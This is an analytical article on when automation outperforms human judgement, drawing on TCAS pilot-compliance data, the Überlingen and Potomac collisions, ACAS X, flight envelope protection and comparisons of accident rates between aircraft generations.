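# When machines outperform human judgement: evidence from aircraft automation, algorithmic trading and navigation

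## What is automated and how performance is compared

Automation means that a machine does some or all of a task that a person used to do, from gathering information to acting on it. Autopilots date from the 1910s. Stock exchanges began to move from the trading floor to computers in the 1970s, and programs now buy and sell shares in fractions of a second. Satellite navigation began as military equipment and became common in ships and cars from the 1990s. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the American aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation more strictly, requiring the device to accomplish the function independently. Much of what pilots and drivers use does not meet this definition, because a person still does part of the work.

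People who favour automation in these fields often claim that machines do better than people in complex situations. There is good evidence for this, but some well-known accidents count against it. Part of the disagreement comes from people meaning different things by "complex" and "better".

### What each system takes over

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Its aim was to provide an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, since automation replaces some of people's work and changes the rest.

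A machine can do much of the work at one stage of a task and none at the next. Wickens (2021) illustrated this with a collision warning aid in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a lecture at NASA. A simple version of the aid displays all nearby aircraft, while a more automated one does some of the pilot's analysis by displaying only those most likely to be a threat. At the stage of choosing a response, the aid may offer options, such as climbing or turning left, or issue a single command to climb. Wickens uses the term "degree of automation" for a combined measure that rises as the machine takes on later stages and does more of the work at each.

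An autopilot mostly carries out the pilot's decisions. The pilot chooses a heading and an altitude, and the autopilot measures how far the aircraft is from them and moves the control surfaces to correct the difference.

The flight management computer does much of what a navigator once did. The crew enters the route, the aircraft's weight and the expected winds. The computer works out the aircraft's position from its sensors and from radio or satellite signals, calculates economical speeds and the point where the descent should begin, and passes targets to the autopilot. The autopilot will fly to a wrongly typed waypoint as precisely as to a correct one. In slides on pilots' situation awareness, Endsley credited these computers with greatly improving navigation accuracy, but also listed misprogramming as a potential cause of catastrophic errors.

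Trading algorithms automate all four stages. The program takes in prices and orders from the exchange, estimates how the price will change or how far a trade will move it, chooses the price, quantity and timing of an order, and sends it. People write the program, set its limits and can switch it off, but they don't approve individual orders.

A route planner normally stops one stage earlier. It combines a map, a satellite position and traffic reports, estimates the travel time of many routes and recommends one. The driver controls the vehicle and can ignore the advice. If a delivery company requires its drivers to follow the planned order of stops, the same software now makes the choice, so the degree of automation also depends on workplace rules.

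### Four kinds of complexity

A decision can be hard because many variables interact. A van with 10 parcels can make its stops in 3,628,800 different orders, and a van with 20 parcels in about 2.4 billion billion. A decision can also be hard because there is little time. Two airliners flying straight at each other at 450 knots (about 830 km/h) each close one nautical mile every four seconds. Some decisions can be hard because neither the machine's designers nor its users have met a similar situation, such as when a crew's instruments disagree in a combination that no manual lists. Finally, a decision can be hard because other parties react to it. When a fund starts to sell a very large holding, other traders notice and lower their bids, so the fund can no longer get the price it had planned on.

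These difficulties often occur separately, and a machine's strength with one is weak evidence of its strength with another. Planning the van's stops takes calculation, which computers do faster than people. Computers may not have the same advantage in new situations, because somebody wrote the program beforehand with a certain range of situations in mind. Tasks with opponents who react fall somewhere in between. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, but the rules of chess stay the same, whereas opposing traders in a market can change their methods overnight.

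Some early experiments on pilots support the claim for many variables and a heavy workload. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes one in which manual control was better when there was a single simple thing to control, but an autopilot was better in a busy cockpit simulator. In another study it describes, pilots who had the autopilot on reported planning less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency. The researchers suggested that the autopilot freed the pilots to think during the emergency.

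### Three comparisons

The simplest comparison tests the machine and the person separately on the same cases. The result depends heavily on which cases the experimenter picks.

Researchers also compare a person and a machine working together with each working alone. Suppose that a person gets 70 cases in 100 right, the machine 90, and the two together 85. Researchers call this augmentation, because the pair does better than the person alone. Synergy would require the pair to do better than the better of the two, which here is the machine. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully report that its aid improves people's decisions, even though the machine does better without them. The pair can also do worse than the person alone. Bainbridge mentions a study in which operators performed worse with a computer aid, because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

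The third comparison is between routine performance, meaning how well the task goes while the automation works as designed, and failure performance, meaning how well people cope when it fails, errs or hands back control. Wickens and colleagues at Michigan measured both with a simulated version of the robotic arm that astronauts operate. Volunteers steered the arm by hand, steered it with an orange line marking the correct path, or supervised an autopilot that followed the line. For six trials everything worked, and performance was faster and more accurate with more automation. On the seventh, the system had the wrong coordinates, so the line ran into a table, and the proximity warning also failed. People supervising the autopilot did worst on that trial. The orange line alone had improved performance in the earlier trials and reduced it only slightly on the last one.

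Wickens compares this to a tree that falls harder the taller it stands. How far performance falls depends partly on design. Wickens reports another experiment in which 48 people with experience of air traffic control used an aid that advised them how to keep aircraft apart. After a run of sound advice, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would send an aircraft into the path of a third aircraft. Performance fell sharply on that first failure, but much less among the half of participants who also had a side-on display of the aircraft's heights.

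Researchers disagree about how far this trade-off reaches beyond the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for it among expert operators performing realistic tasks in a full-scope simulator and reported that it was absent. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" is the degree of automation) that the study had not properly tested the idea. Johnson (2025), writing about industrial work, still presents the trade-off as a clear finding. The robotic arm experiment cannot show whether the trade-off holds for trained crews, because its volunteers had a few hours of practice on a simplified task.

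### Averages and rare events

A machine's failure rate on routine cases can be misleading. In an invented example, a machine fails in 1 in 1,000 routine cases and 60 in 100 rare, unusual ones, while a practised person fails in 1 in 100 routine cases and 10 in 100 unusual ones. The machine fails a tenth as often as the person on routine cases but six times as often on unusual ones, so which of them fails less overall depends on how common the unusual cases are.

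| Share of unusual cases | Machine's failures | Person's failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 160 | 1,009 |
| 1 in 100 | 699 | 1,090 |
| 1 in 20 | 3,095 | 1,450 |

If *p* is the share of unusual cases, the machine's failure rate is 0.001(1 − *p*) + 0.6*p* and the person's is 0.01(1 − *p*) + 0.1*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 0.009/0.509, or about 1 case in 57. The machine has the lower failure rate only when unusual cases are rarer than that, so a change in the mix of cases can reverse the comparison even if neither gets better or worse at either kind of case.

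The table gives every failure equal weight, but a failure in an unusual case may do more harm than one in an ordinary case, as a crash does compared with a rough landing. If it does more than about 18 times the harm, the person causes less total harm than the machine even in the top row. Trials can also miss unusual cases. If these make up 1 in 1,000 cases, a trial of 500 has about a 61% chance of containing none, and its result will then show the machine failing a tenth as often as the person.

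Letting the machine handle the ordinary cases and the person the unusual ones would cut the failures in the top row to about 110, fewer than either would have alone. This works only if somebody recognises the unusual cases in time, and if a person who no longer handles ordinary cases still fails in only 10 out of 100 unusual ones.

### What happens to the person who hands over the easy part

Bainbridge argues that this last condition will often fail. Designers tend to regard the human operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator keeps an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, often the hardest ones. Removing the easy parts of the job can make the difficult parts harder.

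Bainbridge argued that physical skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves an industrial process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects. Somebody who has spent years watching an automatic controller may have become inexperienced again. Knowledge fades as well, because people remember best what they use often, and they understand a process by controlling it and seeing the results. Bainbridge also noticed that operators of manual plants would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must take over suddenly has no time for this, and takeovers happen when something is wrong, which is when the operator needs more skill than usual.

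Skill decay is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time relied on operators who had learned the job by hand, and that later operators would not have that experience. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training. Her suggestions included a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or practice in a simulator, though she pointed out that unforeseen faults can't be simulated.

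Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cites vigilance research in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. And if a computer is used because it takes in more information than a person can, and faster, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them.

Two habits make this worse. Automation complacency is failing to check a machine that has nearly always worked, and automation bias is following a machine's output against other evidence. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues reported in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* that when a machine first fails after a run of correct performance, missing advice exposes complacency and wrong advice triggers automation bias. For example, a pilot who hears no alarm and so never looks at the altimeter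 is complacent, while a driver who follows the route planner past a "road closed" sign shows automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, found that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, and that simple practice does not cure it. Experts are prone to both habits, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

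Bainbridge drew mainly on process plants, with some examples from the cockpit, and she did not measure how much skill people lose or how quickly. Others have found her pattern elsewhere. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviews case studies from three fields and concludes that the ironies remained even as technology became faster and more reliable. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) define "irony" as a solution that makes a problem bigger, and apply the idea to training, procedures and design as well.

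### When human judgement deserves trust

Bainbridge's argument assumes that the practised person was good at the job to begin with. Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds, set out to write about their disagreement over expert intuition and found that they mostly agreed. Their paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), gives two conditions for trusting it. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick and unambiguous feedback. The expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the intuition is right. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

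Burning buildings usually give some sign before they collapse, so an experienced fire commander's hunch has some value. Public information gives no comparable sign of a share's future value, because if it did, the price would already reflect it. An older review that Kahneman and Klein discuss found expertise among test pilots and poor performance among stockbrokers. But Kahneman and Klein's conclusion about finance concerns forecasts of individual shares, and many trading programs do other work, such as splitting a large order into small ones.

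Kahneman and Klein expect algorithms to clearly outperform people in two settings. In the first, the cues are so weak that people miss them or use them inconsistently, while a formula applies them the same way every time. This fits a pooled analysis of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, in which clinicians did better than the formula in only eight. In the second, as with automatic trains at airports, the environment is so predictable that both do nearly perfectly, and algorithms do better because people's attention occasionally lapses. An algorithm also needs the right variables, a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, benefits that justify its cost, and conditions unlikely to change enough to make it obsolete. New situations undermine at least two of these requirements. Kahneman and Klein therefore want people to keep supervising algorithms, but they admit that this is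 hard because operators become passive when an algorithm is in charge.

They apply their conditions to each task separately because they think most professionals are expert in some parts of their work and not in others. An airline pilot can get plenty of practice and immediate feedback on landings. But a serious automation failure may happen once in a career or never, so outside a simulator the pilot has almost no chance to learn from one.

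## Midair collision avoidance: pilots' responses and automatic ones

Collision warnings are also rare in a pilot's career. Airliners carry the Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft and, if a collision looks likely, issues a resolution advisory (RA), an instruction to climb, descend or change vertical speed. In *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski (2020) counted one RA for every 6,567 flight hours in the busy skies of western and central Europe. At that rate, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would receive one about every eight years.

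Midair collision avoidance involves two of the four kinds of complexity, because there is little time and the other aircraft may also manoeuvre. But there are few variables, and the designers knew in advance what two converging aircraft look like.

### How TCAS works

TCAS sends a radio query about once a second, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply automatically, usually with their altitude. It calculates each aircraft's distance from the delay before the reply and uses a directional antenna to estimate a rough bearing. It cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder.

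TCAS calculates the closing speed from the change in distance between replies, then divides the distance by that speed to estimate the time to closest approach. Two aircraft 12 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have 48 seconds. At cruising altitude, TCAS issues a traffic advisory at this point, with a spoken "traffic, traffic" and an amber symbol on the display, so that the crew can look for the other aircraft and get ready to manoeuvre. The RA can follow at 35 seconds, when the aircraft are 8.75 nautical miles apart. Near airports, where aircraft routinely fly closer together, the RA threshold falls to as little as 15 seconds.

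The formula works badly for aircraft closing slowly. Two aircraft a mile apart and closing at 20 knots have three minutes by this calculation, but a slight turn could bring them together much sooner. TCAS therefore also alerts inside a fixed minimum distance. It makes a similar estimate for height and issues an RA only if the aircraft are also about to be at nearly the same altitude.

TCAS compares a climb with a descent and picks the one that should leave more vertical distance. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers exchange messages so that one crew gets an upward instruction and the other a downward one. This coordination matters because a manoeuvre is safe only if the other aircraft does not make the same one.

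A standard climb or descend RA calls for 1,500 feet per minute. The designers assumed that the pilot would begin within five seconds and accelerate at a quarter g, which takes a level aircraft to the required vertical speed in about three more seconds. With 35 seconds' warning, the aircraft will have moved about 700 feet by the closest approach. Each extra second of delay reduces that distance by 25 feet. TCAS repeats its calculation every second and can strengthen, weaken or reverse the instruction.

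### How often pilots follow the instruction

Aircraft automatically report their RAs to ground radar, so researchers can compare each instruction with what the aircraft did next. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) did this for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*. They took 1,176 first RAs that lasted at least eight seconds from 12 months of recordings covering more than nine million flight hours.

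The stricter of two methods counted a response as correct if the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed after eight seconds, and only 37.9% of responses passed. This test is harsh, since a pilot who reacts exactly as the designers assumed will not quite have reached 1,500 feet per minute by then. The lenient method also counted responses in which the aircraft was changing vertical speed as fast as a normal reaction would allow, and 55.0% passed.

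Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts*, an article for airlines, gives a higher figure of 58.7% for airline and cargo flights under the lenient method. Crews did much worse when they had to start a climb or descent.

| Flights and RAs (lenient method) | Correct | Too weak | Absent, opposite or excessive |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flights | 55.0% | 31.4% | 13.5% |
| Airline and cargo flights | 58.7% | 29.8% | 11.5% |
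| Airline and cargo flights, climb and descend RAs only | 33.7% | 44.2% | 22.1% |

The two methods differ most in how often they find that pilots did the opposite of what the RA required, with 34% of responses under the strict method and 1% under the lenient one. Most RAs in the sample were instructions to level off, and the strict method counts an aircraft still climbing after eight seconds as doing the opposite, even if its climb is slowing. Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that the strict method overstates the problem. By either method, pilots responded correctly to no more than about a third of climb and descend RAs.

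American estimates are a little higher. Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, cite a 2010 analysis of radar data that put compliance at 41% for climb RAs and 59% for descend RAs. In their own sample, pilots responded in 56% of 80,955 encounters. But Londner and Moss counted a pilot as responding if the aircraft reached 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds, about a quarter of the vertical speed the RA calls for. The American figures would probably be lower under either European method.

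All these studies measure pilots and TCAS working together, without a comparison group of pilots who have no TCAS. They also provide little evidence on how many collisions poor responses cause. Michalski and Drozdowski looked at the vertical gap between aircraft that passed close to each other. After descend RAs, the gap averaged 393 feet in the five cases where the crew followed the instruction and 250 feet in the nine where the crew did not respond. The gap was larger when crews followed the instruction, as one would expect, but the sample is tiny.

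### Why pilots do something else

EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017) includes a survey of 3,800 pilots, of whom 1,387 had received an RA in the previous five years. Their answers suggest that crews fail to follow about 11% of RAs, far fewer than the radar data indicate. Pilots who manoeuvred too gently may well believe they complied.

Of the 131 pilots who gave a reason for not following a resolution advisory (RA), 45% had seen the other aircraft or were avoiding it by eye. Another 15% said the RA ended before they could act, and 11% were close to the ground. Only five pilots cited a conflicting instruction from a controller, and six did not trust the system. EUROCONTROL judged that about 38% of the cases might have been legitimate.

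International rules require pilots to follow a resolution advisory (RA) unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. A stall or terrain warning therefore takes priority over an RA, but seeing the other aircraft is not a reason to ignore one. American rules are looser and let a crew decline an RA if they have definitely seen the aircraft that caused it and can stay clear of it.

One argument for the American approach is that many RAs occur when nothing has gone wrong. Londner and Moss cite an analysis in which 51% of American RAs came when the aircraft were already safely separated by 500 feet of altitude, and 12% came during approaches to parallel runways. On a parallel approach, a crew told to climb must abandon its landing, often because of an aircraft it can see approaching the other runway. Pilots descending on these approaches responded to only 7% of RAs that told them to climb.

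"Level off" RAs made up 65% of the European sample, and many of them occur when the pilot already plans to level off. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute and its pilot intends to stop 1,000 feet below another aircraft. When it is 1,200 feet below, TCAS calculates from the current climb rate that the two will reach the same height in about 34 seconds. The calculation doesn't include the pilot's plan to level off 200 feet higher. Airbus now fits newer aircraft with a function that slows the climb or descent after a traffic advisory if the aircraft is near its chosen altitude, which should prevent many of these RAs.

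Some wrong responses came from the wording of the alerts. An earlier version of TCAS announced "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", and EUROCONTROL found many cases in which pilots increased their vertical speed when they should have reduced it. The current version announces "Level off, level off".

The argument against pilots trusting their eyes is that they can seldom be sure which aircraft caused the resolution advisory (RA) or where it is going. EUROCONTROL describes a business jet on approach whose crew saw a small Cessna ahead and ignored a "climb" RA, not noticing that the Cessna was also descending. The aircraft passed 0.2 nautical miles apart at the same height. If the crew had complied, the vertical gap would have been more than 250 feet.

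Londner and Moss also simulated nearly four million dangerous encounters, using the radar data to estimate how likely a pilot was to respond in each. When the RA was a climb or descent, more than half of the collision risk came from encounters where the pilot was less likely than average to respond. So pilots may be right to ignore most of the RAs they ignore, but still be least likely to respond in some of the situations where a response matters most.

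### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich, who was working alone and watching two screens, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS issued a "climb" RA to the Tupolev and a "descend" RA to the Boeing. The Boeing's crew followed their RA, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who did not know about the RAs and repeated the instruction to descend. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

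The collision happened because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. If both had followed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed and the other descended. If there had been no TCAS and the Boeing had stayed level, the controller's instruction might have separated them. The rules at the time did not make it clear enough whether TCAS or the controller had priority. International rules now forbid pilots to manoeuvre against an RA.

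TCAS could reverse a resolution advisory (RA) when the other aircraft did not behave as expected, but EUROCONTROL explains that the version then in use could fail to do so if the two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other's altitude while both climbed or both descended. The next version checks whether an aircraft is responding correctly. If it is not, TCAS reverses the RA for the crew that is complying, provided that at least ten seconds have passed since the first RA and at least four seconds remain before the closest approach.

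### Letting the autopilot fly the RA

Pilots usually respond to a resolution advisory (RA) by disconnecting the autopilot and flying the manoeuvre by hand. Airbus offers a mode in which the autopilot flies it. A traffic advisory arms the mode, and an RA engages it. The autopilot then aims for a vertical speed 200 feet per minute inside the permitted range, and afterwards heads back towards the altitude the crew had selected. The pilot can take over at any time, whereas Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from hitting the ground, takes control without waiting for the pilot.

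SESAR, a European research programme for air traffic management, modelled the effect of giving other aircraft such a mode. Its *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA* measures safety by the risk ratio, the probability of a near collision with TCAS divided by the probability without it. In the reference case, 20% of pilots ignored their RAs and the rest responded exactly as the designers intended. The risk ratio was 32.3%, so TCAS removed about two-thirds of the risk.

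The researchers then gave every aircraft the automatic mode and assumed that every RA was followed. With a delay of three or four seconds, the risk ratio fell to between 11.1% and 14.5%, depending on the delay and the acceleration. But if the same 20% of crews still ignored their RAs, it stayed between 30.0% and 32.0%. If compliance did not improve, an autopilot that took seven seconds to react raised the risk above the reference case. Nearly all of the gain therefore comes from more crews complying rather than from the autopilot's quicker or more precise flying.

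This study used only simulations to compare a machine that carries out its own advice with a pilot who carries out the machine's advice. It assumed that 80% of pilots respond perfectly, which is generous given the radar data, so the real benefit of automation could be larger. It could also be smaller, because a crew that distrusts a resolution advisory can still switch the autopilot off. Airbus, which had already built its own version of the automatic system, was among the organisations that approved the report.

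Airbus has since examined more than 130,000 flights by its A350 and A380 aircraft and found that crews left the autopilot on in 91% of RAs. This figure indicates how far crews accept the mode, but it doesn't measure collisions avoided. It also doesn't show whether crews flew the other 9% of RAs correctly, since a pilot can do so after disconnecting the autopilot. It does make SESAR's assumption of near-universal compliance seem more plausible, at least for crews who fly these two types.

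A fast autopilot could also allow later warnings. SESAR simulated resolution advisories (RAs) issued three seconds later than usual, with an autopilot that reacted in two seconds. Fewer aircraft received RAs, and those that did disrupted controllers' plans less, though some other automatic settings were slightly safer.

The automatic mode has the drawback Bainbridge described, since a crew that relies on it gets less practice at flying resolution advisories by hand. Airbus tells airlines to train pilots in both procedures because the automatic mode may be missing or not working. The training programmes Airbus cites recommend practising the procedure at least once every three years.

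### Washington, 2025

On 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The helicopter's crew had told the controller that they had the airliner in sight and asked for visual separation, in which pilots take responsibility for staying clear by eye. The controller agreed.

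The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American accidents, found causes well beyond the two crews. According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the FAA had allowed a helicopter route to run directly beneath an approach path and had not acted on data showing repeated close encounters. The controllers had a heavy workload, and blocked radio transmissions cut off parts of some instructions.

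TCAS worked as designed, but it could not help much. It issues no RAs below about 1,000 feet above the ground, where an instruction to manoeuvre could be dangerous, and the airliner was at roughly 300 feet. The airliner's crew received only a traffic advisory, about 20 seconds before the collision. Avoiding a collision in the last part of the flight was therefore mostly left to people, who had little time and were working at night.

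The NTSB (2026) simulated a different alerting system, based on ADS-B In, which receives the positions that other aircraft broadcast. Most aircraft in busy American airspace must broadcast their position (ADS-B Out), but they do not have to carry ADS-B In. With the simulated system, the airliner's crew would have received a first alert 59 seconds before the collision, giving the helicopter's direction and distance and indicating that it was descending. They would have received a second alert 35 seconds before the collision.

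The simulation covers only the timing of the alerts, not the crew's reaction. The alerts would have shown the pilots where to look but not what to do. Still, the crew would have had about three times as much time as they did. The NTSB wants the equipment to be required wherever ADS-B Out is, and in February 2026 it told Congress that the proposed ALERT Act, as introduced, fell short of this.

### ACAS X

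The FAA has funded work on a successor to TCAS, called ACAS X, since 2008. It can use more sources of information than TCAS, including ADS-B. The bigger change is that ACAS X chooses its advice by looking up the best action in a table that a computer calculated in advance, whereas TCAS applies rules that engineers wrote by hand.

To make the table, engineers start with a statistical model of how the aircraft are likely to move over the next second, given their present positions and any RA in force. They also assign a cost to each event. A near collision costs a great deal and an alert much less, with extra penalties for things like reversing an earlier instruction. A technique called dynamic programming then works backwards from the closest approach, second by second, to find the action with the lowest expected cost in every situation:

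*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *C*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × min *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)

Here *s* is the present situation and *a* is the action. *C* is the immediate cost, *P* is the probability that situation *s′* follows a second later, and the last term is the cost of the best action *a′* available then. The sum runs over all the situations that could follow. One of the possible actions is to do nothing.

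In an invented example, a near collision carries a penalty of 10,000 points and a resolution advisory (RA) carries a penalty of 100. Another aircraft is climbing towards yours and will probably level off. If it keeps climbing, an RA issued now would fail to prevent a near collision 1% of the time, and an RA issued a little later would fail 10% of the time. If the chance that it keeps climbing is 2%, an immediate RA has an expected penalty of 100 + 0.02 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 102. Waiting has an expected penalty of 0.02 × (100 + 0.1 × 10,000) = 22, so the system waits. If the chance is 20%, the expected penalty is 120 for an immediate RA and 220 for waiting, so the system issues the RA. The two penalties are equal when the chance is 10%.

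In flight, ACAS X's sensors cannot measure the other aircraft's position exactly. The system therefore estimates a range of possible positions and speeds about once a second, and uses the probability of each to decide where to look in the table. EUROCONTROL expected this to reduce unnecessary alerts and improve safety, and also expected versions for drones, which could turn as well as climb or descend.

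The quality of the table's advice depends on the model and costs used to compute it. If the engineers in the example had set the cost of an RA at 200, the system would have waited to issue one until the chance that the other aircraft keeps climbing reached about 18%. The model also has to include how pilots respond. Londner and Moss point out that a system might choose "descend" because a standard model of pilots' responses makes it look safer, when real pilots would be more likely to follow "climb". In that case, "climb" is the better advice, even though "descend" would be better if every pilot obeyed.

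## Systems that override the pilot: stall protection, ground avoidance and MCAS

TCAS normally issues an instruction and leaves the pilot to fly it. Three other systems act on the controls whether or not the pilot wants them to. Flight envelope protection keeps an airliner within safe limits of speed, angle and load, and Auto GCAS pulls a fighter aircraft out of a dive. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX lowered the aircraft's nose in response to false readings and led to two crashes that killed 346 people.

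### Limits on what a pilot can command

A wing's lift grows with its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, up to a critical angle. Beyond it, the airflow separates from the upper surface, lift falls and the aircraft stalls. The stall speed depends on weight, flap setting and how hard the aircraft is turning. In an older airliner, a pilot who pulls back far enough on the control column can stall the aircraft at almost any speed.

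In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's control inputs go to computers, which work out how far to move the control surfaces. The Airbus A320 was the first airliner to use these computers to enforce limits. With the flaps up, they limit the load on the wings to 2.5 g, two and a half times normal. They also stop the aircraft from banking beyond 67 degrees or passing a maximum angle of attack set just below the stall. If the pilot holds the stick fully back, the aircraft settles at that maximum angle, and another function applies full engine power.

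Stall protection helps most in an emergency. A pilot who sees a hillside ahead needs all the lift the wing can produce. With protection, the pilot can pull all the way back and let the computers find the edge of the stall. Without it, the pilot has a few seconds to find that edge by feel, which is hard because many variables interact. The relevant comparison is between a pilot with the protection and a pilot without it.

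Manufacturers disagree about whether pilots should be able to fly past the aircraft's limits. Airbus prevents it for most limits. On the Boeing 777, the controls become heavier near the limit, but a pilot who uses enough force can exceed it. Boeing's approach allows for emergencies in which damaging the aircraft is better than hitting something, while Airbus's guards against frightened pilots pulling too hard.

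The computers also need reliable sensors. Airbus's *Safety innovation 7 flight envelope protection* (2023) explains that the protections survive any single failure but can be lost after some combinations of failures. Air France 447 lost its stall protection this way in 2009.

### Accident rates by aircraft generation

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents*, published in February 2026, sorts jets into four generations. The third, from 1980, brought electronic displays, flight management computers and better terrain warnings. The fourth, which began with the A320 in 1988, added fly-by-wire controls with envelope protection. Over the ten years to 2025, the third generation had 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights and the fourth had 0.04. Averaged over 1958 to 2025, the rate of fatal accidents from loss of control in flight was 91% lower in the fourth generation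 than in the third.

Airbus counts no fatal loss-of-control accidents among fourth-generation aircraft in the last decade, against 0.06 per million flights among third-generation aircraft. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Fourth-generation aircraft made about 21 million flights in 2025 alone. Even if they made only 100 million over the whole decade, we would expect six such accidents at the third-generation rate, and the probability of seeing none would be about 1 in 400.

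But the two fleets differ in much more than envelope protection. Airbus itself credits regulation, training and safety culture with part of the long decline in accidents. The company has an interest in the result, since its aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025.

Safety varies widely by airline and region. IATA's *Safety Fact Sheet* (2019), from the airlines' trade association, gives an accident rate of 1.03 per million flights in 2014–2018 for airlines on the register of its safety audit, and 2.76 for the rest. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* describes research that divided countries into three tiers by safety record and found 36.5 times as many deaths per passenger boarding in the third tier as in the first. If the safer airlines also fly the newer aircraft, comparisons between older and newer aircraft will attribute some of the airlines' safety advantage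 to the aircraft.

Wear and tear probably explains less. Hansman (2019), in *Analysis of Impact of Aircraft Age on Safety*, compared jets of different ages using accidents from 1959 to 2012 and found no link between age and the fatal accident rate for aircraft up to 27 years old. A group of manufacturers, leasing companies and financiers supported the study, and they would lose money if countries banned imports of old aircraft. Because figures for individual flights were incomplete, Hansman counted accidents per year of an aircraft's life, so an old aircraft that flew less could look safer than it was.

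Runway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the runway, offer a rough check on how much envelope protection has reduced losses of control. Envelope protection does little to prevent excursions, yet Airbus gives a rate 60% lower for the fourth generation than for the third. If better airlines, airports and crews account for all of that 60%, and reduce losses of control by the same proportion, 40 of every 100 losses of control would remain. The observed figure is 9, so on these assumptions something else removed about three-quarters of the 40. The share left for envelope protection would be larger if, as Airbus says, some of the improvement on runways came from better management of the aircraft's energy, and smaller if airline quality affects loss of control more strongly than it affects runway accidents.

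The figures also depend on how accidents are classified. Airbus excludes accidents caused mainly by a system failure from "loss of control", so a crash caused by a faulty protection system might not count against the protection. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) uses categories from an industry safety team, and its regional tables list one 737 MAX crash under loss of control and the other under system failure. Airbus places the MAX in the third generation, which lacks the fourth generation's type of envelope protection. The two crashes add about 0.01 to the third generation's ten-year rate, so they account for little of the gap. Both manufacturers' figures omit the Air India Boeing 787 crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet classified it. Including it would raise the fourth generation's rate by between 0.005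 and 0.01.

Comparing similar aircraft is more informative than comparing whole generations. Boeing publishes each aircraft type's rate of fatal hull losses since it entered service. A fatal hull loss is an accident that writes off the aircraft and kills someone on board or outside it.

| Aircraft | In service from | Generation | Fatal hull losses | Per million departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737-300, -400 and -500 | 1984 | Third | 21 | 0.27 |
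| 737-600 to -900 | 1997 | Third | 11 | 0.08 |
| 737 MAX | 2017 | Third | 2 | 0.27 |
| A320 family | 1988 | Fourth | 14 | 0.07 |
| A320neo family | 2016 | Fourth | 1 | 0.04 |

The 737-600 to -900 and the A320 family carry similar numbers of passengers on similar routes, and their accident rates are almost the same. The older 737s have a rate more than three times that of their successors, though neither group has the A320's protections. Much of the gap between generations therefore seems to come from older designs in the third generation. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the A320, because its record includes nine earlier years when flying was more dangerous for everybody. There have been so few accidents that either aircraft could be moderately safer than the other.

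Wild (2024), in *Airbus A32x vs Boeing 737 Safety Occurrences*, independently compared the two aircraft families using reports to the International Civil Aviation Organization from 2008 to 2019. Among reported events, the 737 had 10% more accidents than expected and the Airbus family had 9% fewer. The 737 also had more deaths than expected. When Wild left out the MAX crashes, the difference in deaths per accident was no longer statistically significant, but the difference in deaths per reported event still was. He argues for including the crashes because they had more to do with the manufacturer than with the airlines.

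Wild's test treats each death as an independent event, but a single crash can kill everyone on board, so the test overstates the certainty of the difference. A share of reported events also depends on how many minor incidents airlines report. The differences he identifies among fatal accidents concern security, ground handling, fires and engine failures, rather than the losses of control that envelope protection should prevent.

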